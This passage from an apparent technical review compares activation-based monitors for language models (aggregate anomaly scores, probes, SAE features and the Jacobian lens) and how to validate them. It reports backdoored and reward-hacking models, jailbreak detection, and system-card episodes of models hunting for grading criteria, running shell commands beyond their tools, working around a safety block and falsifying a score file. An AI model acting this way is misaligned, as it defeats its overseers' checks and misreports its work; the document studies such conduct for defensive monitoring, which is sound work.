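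Watching 1,280 directions separately creates many chances of a false alarm, but Zhong and Raghunathan can bound the rate with a short argument. Consider one direction and *n* harmless exchanges drawn from the same traffic. Each exchange is equally likely to have the highest value, so the chance that the newest one sets a record is 1/*n*. The same holds for the lowest value. The chance of a false alarm on one direction is therefore 2/*n*, and for *t* directions it is at most

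2*t*/*n*

With *t* = 1,280, the bound is 2,560/*n*. It falls to 1% only when *n* reaches 256,000. After 50,000 exchanges, the size of the reference sample in the backdoor tests, it is still about 5%. (The full system skips the last three layers and keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's. That makes 2,320 ranges and raises the requirement to 464,000.)

Actual false positive rates were much lower than the bound, averaging between 0.2% and 0.7% for the different kinds of backdoored model. The bound is higher because it adds up the risks as if no two directions gave a false alarm on the same exchange. In practice, one odd exchange can fall outside several ranges at once and still count as a single false alarm. When Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell in proportion to 1/*n*, as expected. They plotted it beside reference curves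 of 200/*n* and 500/*n*, both far below the bound of 2,560/*n*.

The argument depends on later traffic coming from the same source as the sample. The false positive rate for one of the backdoored models was 0.78% on held-out reference traffic and 1.3% on prompts from a different chat service.

#### Detection rates

The backdoor tests used versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The table shows the share of triggered exchanges that WeightWatch flagged by the end of the reply, averaged where there were several models.

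| How the backdoor was trained | Trigger | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Small add-on weights (LoRA) | Four types | 100% each |
| Small add-on weights (LoRA) | Any one of several phrases | 66.7% |
| All weights | One phrase | 100% |
| All weights | Two phrases together | 100% |
| All weights | Either of two phrases | 93.3% |
| Corrupted human feedback | One phrase | 99.8% |

Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the model's use of common words as triggers led to the 66.7% result. Two of the triggers were "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in the reference traffic and could have widened the normal ranges. They trained a replacement model with three rare phrases as triggers. The share flagged from the prompt alone rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the reply rose only from 66.7% to 69.7%, so common words probably explain at most part of the result.

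The results also depend on how well the test models were trained. An earlier set of backdoored models, trained on a small and inconsistent dataset, often wrote incoherent text. In the fully fine-tuned models from that set, WeightWatch caught 99%, 56% and 73% of completions for the three types of trigger. In new models trained on cleaner data, it caught 100%, 100% and 93%.

A second set of tests used models that developers had trained to forget a topic, and the monitor had to flag questions about that topic. It flagged 91% of them for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, 95% for one trained to suppress harmful content, and only 36% for one trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking. False positive rates stayed below 1.8%. Zhong and Raghunathan used a language model to remove conversations on the forgotten topic from the reference traffic. An operator who didn't know the topic couldn't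 do this, and any such conversations left in would widen the ranges.

Separate directions also let an investigator examine what each one responds to. Zhong and Raghunathan collected the conversations that set the highest and lowest value for each direction. For the model trained to forget Harry Potter, 94 of these conversations mentioned him, compared with at most four for each of five other models. They also had a language model describe each direction from its extreme conversations. The descriptions for Qwen 2.5 7B mentioned emoji far more often than those for two other chat models. On prompts that invited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, and the other two models used them in 26% and 6%.

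#### One norm against many ranges

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested a summed magnitude on the five models with corrupted human feedback. They gave each prompt to both the original and the fine-tuned model, subtracted one activation from the other, and measured the length of the difference, whose square is a sum over all directions. At the alarm threshold, 98% of a sample of ordinary prompts raised no alarm.

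| Model | WeightWatch: harmful, with trigger | Length of difference: harmful, with trigger | Length of difference: harmful, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.5% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.5% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.8% | 73.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.8% | 69.7% |

In three of the five models, the length set off the alarm more often when the trigger was absent than when it was present. Fine-tuning had taught these models to refuse harmful requests but to comply when the trigger was present. Both behaviors make the activations differ from the original model's, and because the length is measured after these differences are added together, it doesn't show which behavior is responsible.

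The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of summing, though. The length came from one token in one middle layer, while WeightWatch checked every token in most layers. (Measuring the length on all tokens didn't work because of massive activations.) The two methods also used different directions, and the choice of directions can determine the outcome. When Zhong and Raghunathan took them from the fine-tuned weights alone, without subtracting the original weights, separate ranges still caught every trigger in two of the five models, but only 7% in another, with a false positive rate of almost 10%.

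### Scoring a batch instead of one exchange

All the alarms so far apply to single exchanges, except the quantum entropy score. A shift too small to detect in one exchange can be detected in the average of many. Suppose target cases raise one known reading by half a standard deviation. At a false positive rate of 1%, checking exchanges one at a time detects 3.4% of these cases. If they make up a tenth of all traffic, the average reading rises by 0.05 standard deviations. In a batch of 3,600 exchanges, that rise is three times the standard error of the average, and a test with the same false positive rate detects it about three times in four.

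Dilution is expensive, however. If only 1% of the traffic is affected, the batch has to be a hundred times larger, or 360,000 exchanges.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies this idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The paper argues for testing prompts in batches because attackers who keep revising their prompts can evade even strong defences that check one exchange at a time. The method needs no examples of attacks, since it tests whether the hidden states of incoming prompts come from the same distribution as those of an attack-free sample.

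The test returns an anomaly score for the batch and the features in activation space that account for the difference. On a collection of Llama 3 jailbreaks, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The features divided the jailbreaks into two nearly orthogonal groups: prompts that wrap the request in scaffolding and prompts that ask directly. The same division appeared in harmless prompts, so it may describe how people phrase requests in general. An alarm based on it would need checking against harmless prompts phrased the same way.

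An alarm on a batch doesn't identify the exchanges responsible, but an operator could use the returned features to rank the exchanges and read the most extreme first.

### Sums and named readouts on the same traffic

A direct test would compare the recall of *S*(*h*) with that of a set of named readouts, each with its own threshold, on the same traffic and at the same overall false positive rate. Neither Chen, nor Johnston and colleagues, nor Zhong and Raghunathan ran this test. The comparison between WeightWatch and the length of the difference comes close, but its separate directions are unnamed.

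In a smaller comparison within the quirky-model experiments, Johnston and colleagues tested a named readout alongside the Mahalanobis distance. It was a probe trained on labelled examples to tell common misconceptions from correct statements. They hoped its reading would also rise when a model used a faulty rule. On Mistral, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.642 over all tasks, against 0.816 for the distance. The table gives the AUROC for four tasks, averaged over layers.

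| Task | Mahalanobis distance | "Misconception" probe |
|---|---|---|
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.812 | 0.743 |
| Addition | 0.891 | 0.447 |
| Multiplication | 0.857 | 0.497 |
| Modular addition | 0.875 | 0.499 |

The probe performed fairly close to the distance on a geography question, where a wrong answer might resemble a misconception, but no better than chance on arithmetic. A named readout can fail completely when the target doesn't fit its name, while an unlabelled total may still respond. But the comparison favoured the distance, because its normal range was set using trusted examples of each task, while the probe was trained on general statements. The result for a single probe also doesn't show how a whole set of named readouts would perform, since one of them might have fitted arithmetic better.

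*TERM* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, allows a direct test because it runs six monitoring signals on the same unmodified replies from three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. It measures how many jailbreak prompts each signal catches within the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens, with thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate on separate data. A prompt counts as a positive case if it comes from a jailbreak collection, even if the model refused it. Recall therefore measures how well a signal detects attempted attacks, and a signal could score highly by detecting their unusual wording.

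## How well do named readouts detect what their names say?

Named readouts detect their targets well in text that resembles the examples their names are based on. They do worse when the target is rare or appears in an unfamiliar combination, and there is no readout for a harm that nobody has named. A name can come from the labels on a probe's training examples, a description of an SAE feature, or a word in the model's vocabulary, and how much an operator can infer from an alarm depends on which of these it came from.

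### Probes: names from training labels

Training a probe finds the direction that best separates the labelled examples, and the probe is named after those labels. If most of the passages labelled deceptive are also about money, a direction that partly tracks money will fit the labels well and still be called "deception".

An experiment on reward hacking shows how much a readout depends on what its labels mark. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task, for example by stuffing an essay with keywords. In the ICLR workshop paper *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B on mixtures of ordinary instructions and reward-hacking examples, with the share of reward-hacking examples ranging from 0% to 100%.

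Their monitor reads the last four layers. For each layer and token, an SAE converts the activation into the strengths of 8,000 features, the monitor reduces these to principal components, and a logistic regression turns the components into a probability of reward hacking. The monitor averages the probabilities over tokens and then over layers, and raises an alarm if the result reaches 0.5. The name "reward hacking" comes from the training labels, so nobody has to name the individual features.

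Those labels mark which version of the model produced an activation, so every token from the 100% version counts as reward hacking and every token from the 0% version as normal, even if a particular reply from the 100% version was honest. Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor by having GPT-4o judge the replies and comparing its judgments with the monitor's alarms. The table gives the F1 scores for replies without step-by-step reasoning.

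| Reward-hacking share of the fine-tuning data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor was fitted only on the 0% and 100% versions, so the results for the other four show that it transfers to unseen models. On the 0% versions, it agreed with GPT-4o about every reply.

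The remaining scores are harder to interpret. F1 is high for almost any monitor when most replies are hacks. If 90% of a version's replies are hacks, a monitor that raises an alarm on every reply scores 0.95. The monitor may also be detecting the fine-tuning instead of reward hacking. Its average probability rose with the share of reward-hacking data. This could be because the more heavily trained versions hacked more often, or because all their activations, including those behind honest replies, were more like the 100% version's. Comparing honest and hacking replies from the same version would separate the two explanations.

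When the models reasoned step by step, the signal started high and then fell in Llama, but rose towards the end in Qwen. In Falcon, it rose late in the 5% and 10% versions and was more even in the others. These patterns held for reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens. An operator who wants to stop a reply early would therefore have a better chance with Llama than with Qwen. Averaging over the whole span dilutes the signal in both. Step-by-step reasoning also raised the average reading in some of the lightly trained versions, mainly those of Llama and Falcon, but left the 0% versions low.

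### SAE features: names written after training

The name of an SAE feature rests on the texts on which it responds most strongly. Those texts show what a very high reading tends to mean. They don't show what a moderate reading means, or how many passages on the same subject leave the feature at zero, which is what determines recall. (Tests of whether the name is right come in the next section.)

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, supplied the best-known evidence against using SAE features as detectors. The features' F1 score was 0.702 when the test had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but 0.239 when positives were rare. Part of such a drop occurs because F1 falls as positives become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. For example, a detector with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 11% has an F1 of 0.70 on balanced data. At the same threshold, it scores 0.10 if one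 example in a hundred is positive and 0.001 if one in ten thousand is, because false alarms then far outnumber the cases it catches.

Later work tested whether SAEs lose the relevant information or whether single features capture it poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on many SAE features and found no advantage over classifiers on raw activations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, repeated the comparison on eight text-classification datasets. With the small model Pythia-70M, both kinds of classifier averaged 92.21% accuracy. With Gemma-2-2B, classifiers on SAE features reached 94.63% and those on raw activations 95.62%.

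So the SAE keeps most of the information, at least for these tasks, and a trained classifier can recover it from many features. A monitor that applies a threshold to one feature, chosen by its description, uses neither a trained classifier nor the other features. But an operator with enough labelled examples to train that classifier could usually train one on the raw activations instead and do about as well.

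### SAE features on Anthropic's training transcripts

SAE features have been more useful for finding cases that nobody had labelled. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes a search through transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. These transcripts record the model working on tasks set by the developer, not live traffic from users.

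Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, then listed concepts including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, distress and evaluation awareness (signs that the model represents its situation as a test). For each concept, an automated pipeline built contrastive pairs (matched texts with and without the concept) and used them to identify the corresponding features. The researchers added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

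At intervals during training, the pipeline sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's maximum activation over each transcript. It flagged a transcript if a feature's maximum was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters. The pipeline dropped clusters in which a feature had activated for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character. It then filtered the remaining clusters for notable or worrying behaviour, and people read the most concerning ones.

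The system card describes three of the episodes found this way:

- The model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active during the search.
- The model had a task in a web browser that it concluded it couldn't complete with its tools. It opened the application finder and used it to run shell commands. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active.
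- The model had to delete files but, because of a bug, had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them. A feature named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this.

The first two names fit the behaviour well, but the fit of the third is less clear because emptying the files was a valid solution to the task. Anthropic still worried that training on the episode could teach the model to ignore implied restrictions.

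These episodes show that the features can lead people to behaviour worth examining, but Anthropic reports neither the search's recall nor its false positive rate. The false positive rate can be partly estimated from the threshold, which is set so that each feature flags 1% of transcripts like those in the calibration set, whether or not anything is wrong with them. Twenty features would flag up to 20%, or 18% if they responded independently. Long transcripts are more likely to exceed the threshold because they have more tokens at which a maximum can occur. The clustering and filtering that reduced the flagged transcripts to a manageable number need a batch of finished transcripts, so they couldn't stop a reply in progress.

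Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the search revealed, but never used the feature readings as a training signal. Penalising high readings could have taught the model to keep them low without changing its behaviour.

#### How closely the names fit

A separate investigation in the system card compares feature names with other evidence about early versions of the model. In one case, a safety classifier blocked the model from adding a flag to a script because the flag would skip permission checks. The model wrote that the block was right, then produced a version that let the user add the flag at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active while the model planned this version, although the text didn't mention concealment.

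The researchers also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. Its descriptions from when the model was first blocked presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check but did not show that the model represented the act as wrong. An operator would have been mistaken to treat "secrecy" as proof of bad intent. The verbalizer's descriptions aren't conclusive either, since Anthropic warns that it can invent details.

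A high reading also doesn't show what the model will do next. When the researchers artificially strengthened features related to transgressive actions, the model became more likely to carry out such actions in some contexts and less likely in others. Where it became less likely, the stronger signal seemed to make the transgression more salient and lead to caution or refusal. An alarm on such a feature can therefore go off whether the model is about to break a rule or refuse.

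Claude Opus 4.7 went through the same procedure with a similar list of concepts, according to its system card. Evaluation awareness has become more important since then. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It lists interpretability research among its sources of evidence, alongside training monitoring, transcript reviews and outside tests. Stated suspicion is already visible in the text, so a readout for evaluation awareness is most useful when the model doesn't mention it.

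### The Jacobian lens: names from the vocabulary

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gets its names by calculation. For each token in a model's vocabulary, it finds the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* sets out the method in these steps:

1. Take the activation *h*ₜ at token *t* in some middle layer and consider a tiny change to it. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activation *g*ₛ at the same token and at later ones. For small changes the relationship is linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian, ∂*g*ₛ/∂*h*ₜ, describes it. Each of its entries tells how much one number in *g*ₛ changes per unit of change in one number in *h*ₜ.
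2. Average this matrix over the starting tokens *t*, over the same and later tokens *s*, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the text used in pretraining. The result is one matrix *J* for the layer.
3. Multiply *J* by the unembedding matrix *W*ᵤ, which turns final-layer activations into a score for every token. The product *W*ᵤ*J* has one row per token, and each row is a direction in the middle layer.
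4. To read one word, take the dot product of its row *v* with the activation, *v*·*h*. To read all of them, rank the tokens by score and look at the top of the list.

The averaging in step 2 distinguishes a direction's general link to a word from its use in one text. Suppose a small change along the direction raises the score of "fraud" by 3 in one prompt and lowers it by 1.5 in two others. The average is 0, so the direction has no general link to the word. If the change raises the score by 1 in all three prompts, the average is 1. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and applies *W*ᵤ directly to the middle layer. It agrees closely with the J-lens in the last few layers but is less reliable in earlier ones.

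The dot product in step 4 has the same form as the named readout *r*ᵢ(*h*) with the constant *b*ᵢ set to zero. The researchers compared it with a threshold to test whether a given concept was present. Nobody has to guess the name from examples, but the name means only that, on average and to a first approximation, moving along this direction makes the model more likely to say "fraud". When the readout is high, the model could be committing fraud, detecting it or answering a question about it.

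In Anthropic's examples, "fake" appears when the model reads search results planted to manipulate it, when it reads a staged scenario, and when a model trained to sabotage code starts a reply. An alarm triggered by "fake" alone therefore can't distinguish an attack on the model from a test or from misconduct by the model.

The basic method also covers only concepts that fit in one token, so it may have a direction for "fraud" but has none for "credential theft", although the researchers describe extensions for phrases. Readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers, and in the last few layers they switch to showing the next word of the output.

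#### Small signals that drive reasoning

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so the J-lens directions together may span the whole activation space, but only a few are strongly active at once. The researchers define the J-space as the set of points that can be reached by adding a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations in any layer.

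To test how much this small part matters, the researchers then split the model's full representation of a concept, such as a sport, into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of 6% to 7% of the variance. They had the model think of an item and name it, and swapped its choice for another item along one part or the other, at equal strength. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space part, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

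The J-space also carries intermediate steps of reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. "Spider" appears in the J-lens readings though not in the prompt or the answer, and when the researchers replaced it with "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. When they removed the most active J-space content, the model still wrote fluently and classified sentiment about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero.

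An aggregate score could easily miss such a signal. If the J-space contributes 6% of a sum of squares and its contribution doubles, the total rises by only 6%.

#### What the J-lens catches and misses

Anthropic's audits give several examples of J-lens readings that matched misconduct. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, testers asked it to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" was active as it typed the false values. In the model trained to sabotage code, "fraud", "secretly" and "deliberately" were active at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests, even when the output looked normal. An unmodified model showed no such readings. This comparison makes the second example more useful for monitoring, but it doesn't give a false positive rate over a large sample of harmless requests.

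Readings can also affect how to interpret a safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in a scenario designed to tempt it, but the directions named "fake" and "fictional" were active while it read the emails. When the researchers suppressed these and similar directions, the model threatened blackmail in some runs, so the readings had picked up something that influenced its behaviour.

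False alarms are likely when a text only mentions the concept a readout is named for. Mentioning a concept can activate its direction almost as strongly as an instruction to think about it. An instruction to ignore the concept also activates it, though less strongly. A "fraud" readout could easily give a false alarm when a bank employee asks how to prevent fraud.

The J-lens can also miss information that the model is using. In one test, the researchers gave a model a passage about past events and asked for the next word. Its prediction fit the tense, but "past" appeared in the readings only when they asked about the time of the events. In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model worked with a Spanish passage. The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage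 in fluent Spanish when asked.

Well-practised skills seem to bypass the J-space, so a harmful behaviour that training had made automatic might leave no word to read. The sabotage example is some evidence against this, since training did leave words behind in that model, but we can't tell from one model how often that happens.

### New combinations of concepts

All of these directions come from a sample of text, and the sample can't contain every combination of concepts. A toy probe shows what can go wrong. Three concepts share an activation with only two entries: "deception" adds (1, 0), "finance" adds (0, 1) and "medicine" adds (−0.8, −0.6). In the training examples, deception always occurs with finance, and the harmless texts are about the finances of medicine. The probe that separates the two groups halfway is

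*r*(*h*) = 3*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1, with an alarm when *r*(*h*) is above 0

Deception contributes +3 to this reading, finance +1 and medicine −3.

| Concepts present | In the training data? | Reading | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and finance | Yes | 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 | Yes |
| Finance and medicine | Yes | 1 − 3 − 1 = −3 | No |
| Deception and medicine | No | 3 − 3 − 1 = −1 | No (missed) |

The probe classifies its training data perfectly but misses medical deception. Its threshold is set for inputs where finance is always present, and the medicine direction happens to point away from deception because the space has too few dimensions to keep the features separate. Labelled examples of medical deception would fix this probe, but a real model has far too many possible combinations of features to collect examples of them all.

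Barin-Pacela and colleagues study this problem under superposition, where a model represents more concepts than its activations have entries. Each concept can still add its own direction, as in the toy example, but a straight boundary may no longer separate activations that contain the concept from those that don't. They cite theoretical results for a million concepts, of which 100 are active at a time. A nonlinear method can recover the active ones from about 920 entries, but a linear readout needs about 20,000, far more than the 4,096 in a typical model.

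The researchers tested several methods on artificial data in which they knew the true concepts. As in the toy example, they withheld certain combinations from training and tested on those. With up to 500 concepts, linear probes identified the target in about 83% of the new cases. A slower method, which learns a dictionary of directions and then solves for the best sparse combination separately for each activation, reached 92%. Given the true directions, the same solver reached about 97%, even with 10,000 concepts, so the activations contained information that the probes did not recover.

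SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probes on the new combinations, and more training data didn't help them. To find out why, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the directions that an SAE had learned and replaced its quick encoder with the slow solver. Recovery hardly improved, because many of the directions were substantially wrong. This is worse for a monitor than a bad name, which an operator can correct, because no name will be accurate if the direction mixes several concepts.

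At 5,000 concepts, the slower method also learned poor directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.25 to the true ones. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 95.79%, only slightly above the 95.62% for probes on raw activations. That test used familiar kinds of text because no public natural-language benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts. Nobody has yet measured how often probes on large models miss a new combination.

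### Harms that nobody named

The most serious limit of named readouts is coverage. A monitor with readouts for cyber attacks, deception and self-harm has no alarm for a harm outside that list. The SAE may contain a direction for that harm, but the monitor doesn't read it, and a probe can't be trained until someone collects examples. Anthropic's list for Mythos Preview began with concepts chosen in advance and grew as researchers came across other features in transcripts. Each addition helps detect later cases of the same kind, but someone has to find the first case by other means.

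One reply is to give the monitor broader concepts, such as the "high-stakes" concept used in the probes of McKenzie and colleagues, described earlier. Such a probe might flag a plan to tamper with a town's water supply even if none of its training examples involved water, because the possible consequences resemble those of other dangerous requests.

A broad concept like "high-stakes exchange" covers more harms but also more harmless traffic, such as a nurse checking the dose of a heart drug. A reviewer can learn from the alarm that the answer matters, but not what might be wrong with it, so the alarm is a better reason to review a reply than to block it.

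Even a concept as broad as "high stakes" leaves out some misconduct. The reward-hacking examples that Wilhelm and colleagues used come from everyday tasks in which little depends on the answer, yet models trained on such examples can develop broader misbehaviour. A "high stakes" readout would probably stay low for a model that pads an essay with keywords. A broad probe can also miss an unlisted harm that combines familiar concepts in a new way, as the toy probe missed medical deception, because its name is still a summary of labelled examples.

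The J-lens can also widen coverage because it has a direction for every token, so an operator can read the most active words without choosing them beforehand. This is practical for an investigator with one suspicious transcript, but an automatic alarm that watches every word needs a higher threshold for each one to limit false positives. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an overall false positive rate of 1%, dividing that rate equally among the tokens leaves each with a rate of one in ten million. If readings are normally distributed, this raises each token's threshold to about 5.2 standard deviations. An operator can lower the threshold by watching fewer words, but must then choose them beforehand.

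## How can each kind be validated before anyone relies on it?

An operator can validate an aggregate score by measuring its false positive rate and recall, and by checking that it responds to more than the length, topic or language of an exchange. A named readout needs the same tests, plus a check that it tracks what its name describes. SAE features often fail this check. In experiments from 2026, features that seemed to track reasoning responded to a few stock words, and features named after a topic missed up to a third of Serbian sentences about that topic.

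### Testing an aggregate score

#### The threshold and later traffic

The threshold comes from reference traffic, and a small sample can put it in the wrong place. Suppose an operator sets it at the highest total among *m* harmless exchanges. The true false positive rate will still be above 5% if all *m* exchanges happen to come from the lower 95% of harmless traffic. The chance of that is 0.95 to the power *m*, which first drops below 5% at *m* = 59. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the general rule. To have confidence 1 − *δ* that the false positive rate is at most *α*, an operator needs

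*m* ≥ log *δ* / log(1 − *α*)

independent harmless exchanges. At 95% confidence, this is 59 exchanges for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. These are minimums. With exactly 59 exchanges the threshold has to be the highest total in the sample, which may be too high to catch much. With 372, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score for the same 5%.

The rule also affects named readouts. With 100 of them, each must meet the 0.01% rate from the earlier worked example, so certifying them one by one takes about a hundred times as much reference traffic as certifying one total. An operator can avoid this by putting all the readings on a common scale and setting one threshold for the largest.

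The exchanges also have to be independent, so a hundred attempts at the same task don't count as a hundred exchanges. In one of Gao's experiments, an agent operated customer-management software, and the calibration data covered only 23 distinct harmless tasks. That was too few to set a threshold even for a rate of 10%, which takes 29 tasks.

Next, the operator checks the threshold on later traffic. At a false positive rate of 1%, 10,000 harmless exchanges should set off about 100 alarms, with a standard deviation of 10. A count of 150 would mean something has changed, but someone has to read the flagged exchanges to find out whether the cause is a new harmless use or real misuse. An update to the model changes the activations, so each version needs its own reference sample.

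A threshold can fail even when the model hasn't changed. In a test on an agent that read attackers' instructions hidden in its tool results, a threshold that Gao had set for a 10% false positive rate flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a count that high would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time. Both sets used the same model and threshold, but the tasks were different.

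#### Planted cases

To measure recall, the operator plants known target cases in the traffic and counts how many the monitor flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 82% to 95%. The planted cases should match real exchanges in format and length, since otherwise the monitor may be detecting those differences instead of the target. If the operator uses the planted cases to choose the layer or the pooling rule, the final recall estimate needs a fresh set of cases.

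The estimate covers only the kinds of case that somebody thought to plant. The main attraction of an aggregate score is that it may also respond to other harms, but no test can measure its recall on them in advance. People who try to evade a monitor can make any of these estimates too optimistic, so the operator also needs adversarial tests.

#### Random subspaces and vector length

A total may detect the planted cases only because their activation vectors are longer. The operator can check this by using the squared length of *h* alone as a monitor, at the same false positive rate. If the total catches no more planted cases than the length does, the choice of subspaces has not improved detection.

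In a similar check, the operator compares the recall of the real set of subspaces with that of perhaps 100 random sets with the same dimensions. A random subspace of 161 dimensions in a space of 3,584 contains, on average, 4.5% of an activation's squared length, so a total over random subspaces roughly tracks the length. Chen's comparison with random reference points, described earlier, was a check of this type.

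Other simple quantities can also explain a signal. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tested a linear probe on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The probe's readings had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the model's prediction error at each token. This fell to 0.289 after controlling for the model's confidence in its top prediction and the length of the activation, and confidence accounted for the whole drop. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed 60% of the signal on average. As with entropy, an operator can read confidence from the model's output, so only the signal that remains after the control is useful.

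Carmichael tested the sum of all squared entries with the same controls and got −0.010, compared with 0.282 for a learned probe at the same layer. The low result was nearly certain in advance, because that sum is the square of the vector's length and length was one of the controls. It is therefore weak evidence against summed scores in general, and a sum over selected subspaces could pass the same test.

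#### Length, topic and language

Long exchanges give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If each token has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless exchange of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of setting off the alarm, and one of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance. The operator can set separate thresholds for different lengths, or at least compare planted cases with harmless exchanges of the same length.

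A false positive rate averaged over all traffic can also hide a group with a much higher rate. If 95% of exchanges are in English with a false positive rate of 0.5%, and the other 5% are in other languages with a rate of 10.5%, the overall rate is 1%. Gao found that one text-based monitor had a false positive rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging program Slack.

Topic can distort recall in the same way. If all the planted cases are about chemistry and little of the reference traffic is, a total that responds to chemistry will seem to detect chemical weapons. To rule this out, the operator has to measure the false positive rate on harmless chemistry questions.

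#### What a correct false positive rate leaves open

The operator sets the false positive rate by choosing the threshold, so meeting the target rate isn't evidence about what the score measures. With a suitable threshold, the number of commas in a reply would have a false positive rate of 1%. A random number would too, but it would also flag only 1% of harmful exchanges.

High recall on planted cases is better evidence, but it doesn't show what else the total responds to. To learn what the alarms have in common, reviewers have to read flagged exchanges mixed with unflagged ones of similar length and topic, without knowing which are which. If they can't find a difference, an alarm means only that the exchange was unusual for the model.

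### Testing a named readout

Like a summed signal, a named readout needs a threshold, a check on later traffic and planted cases. It also needs tests of whether it measures what its name says. The simplest is to try it on labelled cases that weren't used to fit it. These should come from a different source than the training examples, and the operator has to check for overlap. In a public dataset for predicting when a model will refuse a request, Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. The probe did about as well on the other 762, which showed that the overlap hadn't inflated its score.

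#### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a text that uses the target concept's vocabulary but isn't an example of the concept, such as a leaflet on preventing fraud for a "fraud" readout. The opposite test uses a real case, rewritten to keep the concept without the usual words.

SAE features did badly on both tests in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared passages of step-by-step reasoning with ordinary web text and, for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, picked the 100 features whose strongest responses differed most. By the usual standard, these were "reasoning" features.

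The researchers then took the words that activated each feature most and inserted a few, typically three, into web text that contained no reasoning. In each combination, 45% to 90% of the features responded significantly more than before, though some of these increases were small. In the 14 combinations for the three main models, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect, a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

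For the features that passed, a language model looked for counterexamples. It guessed what each feature responded to, wrote non-reasoning text that matched the guess, and reworded the reasoning passages so they no longer matched. New text counted as a false positive if it raised the feature above half its peak on the original passages. A reworded passage counted as a miss if the feature stayed below 5% of that peak. None of the 248 features tested this way met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

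This second test is stricter than a monitor needs. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped once it had found three false positives and three misses. A readout with 90% recall would have exceptions like these too. The word-insertion result is more worrying for an operator, because ordinary users can easily write the same few words by accident.

Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might prefer such words. Suppose the word "wait" in reasoning passages adds 3 to an activation along one direction. The reasoning itself adds another signal of length 3, but it is spread evenly over 100 other directions, so each gets only 0.3. SAE training penalises active features, and a penalty that removes any reading below 0.5 would keep the word and lose the reasoning signal. This explanation relies on an idealised model, and it doesn't rule out that many features together carry the reasoning signal.

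The feature names in Anthropic's search of training transcripts need the same tests, although the matched pairs in that search probably had more words in common than reasoning passages and web text do.

#### Other languages and wordings

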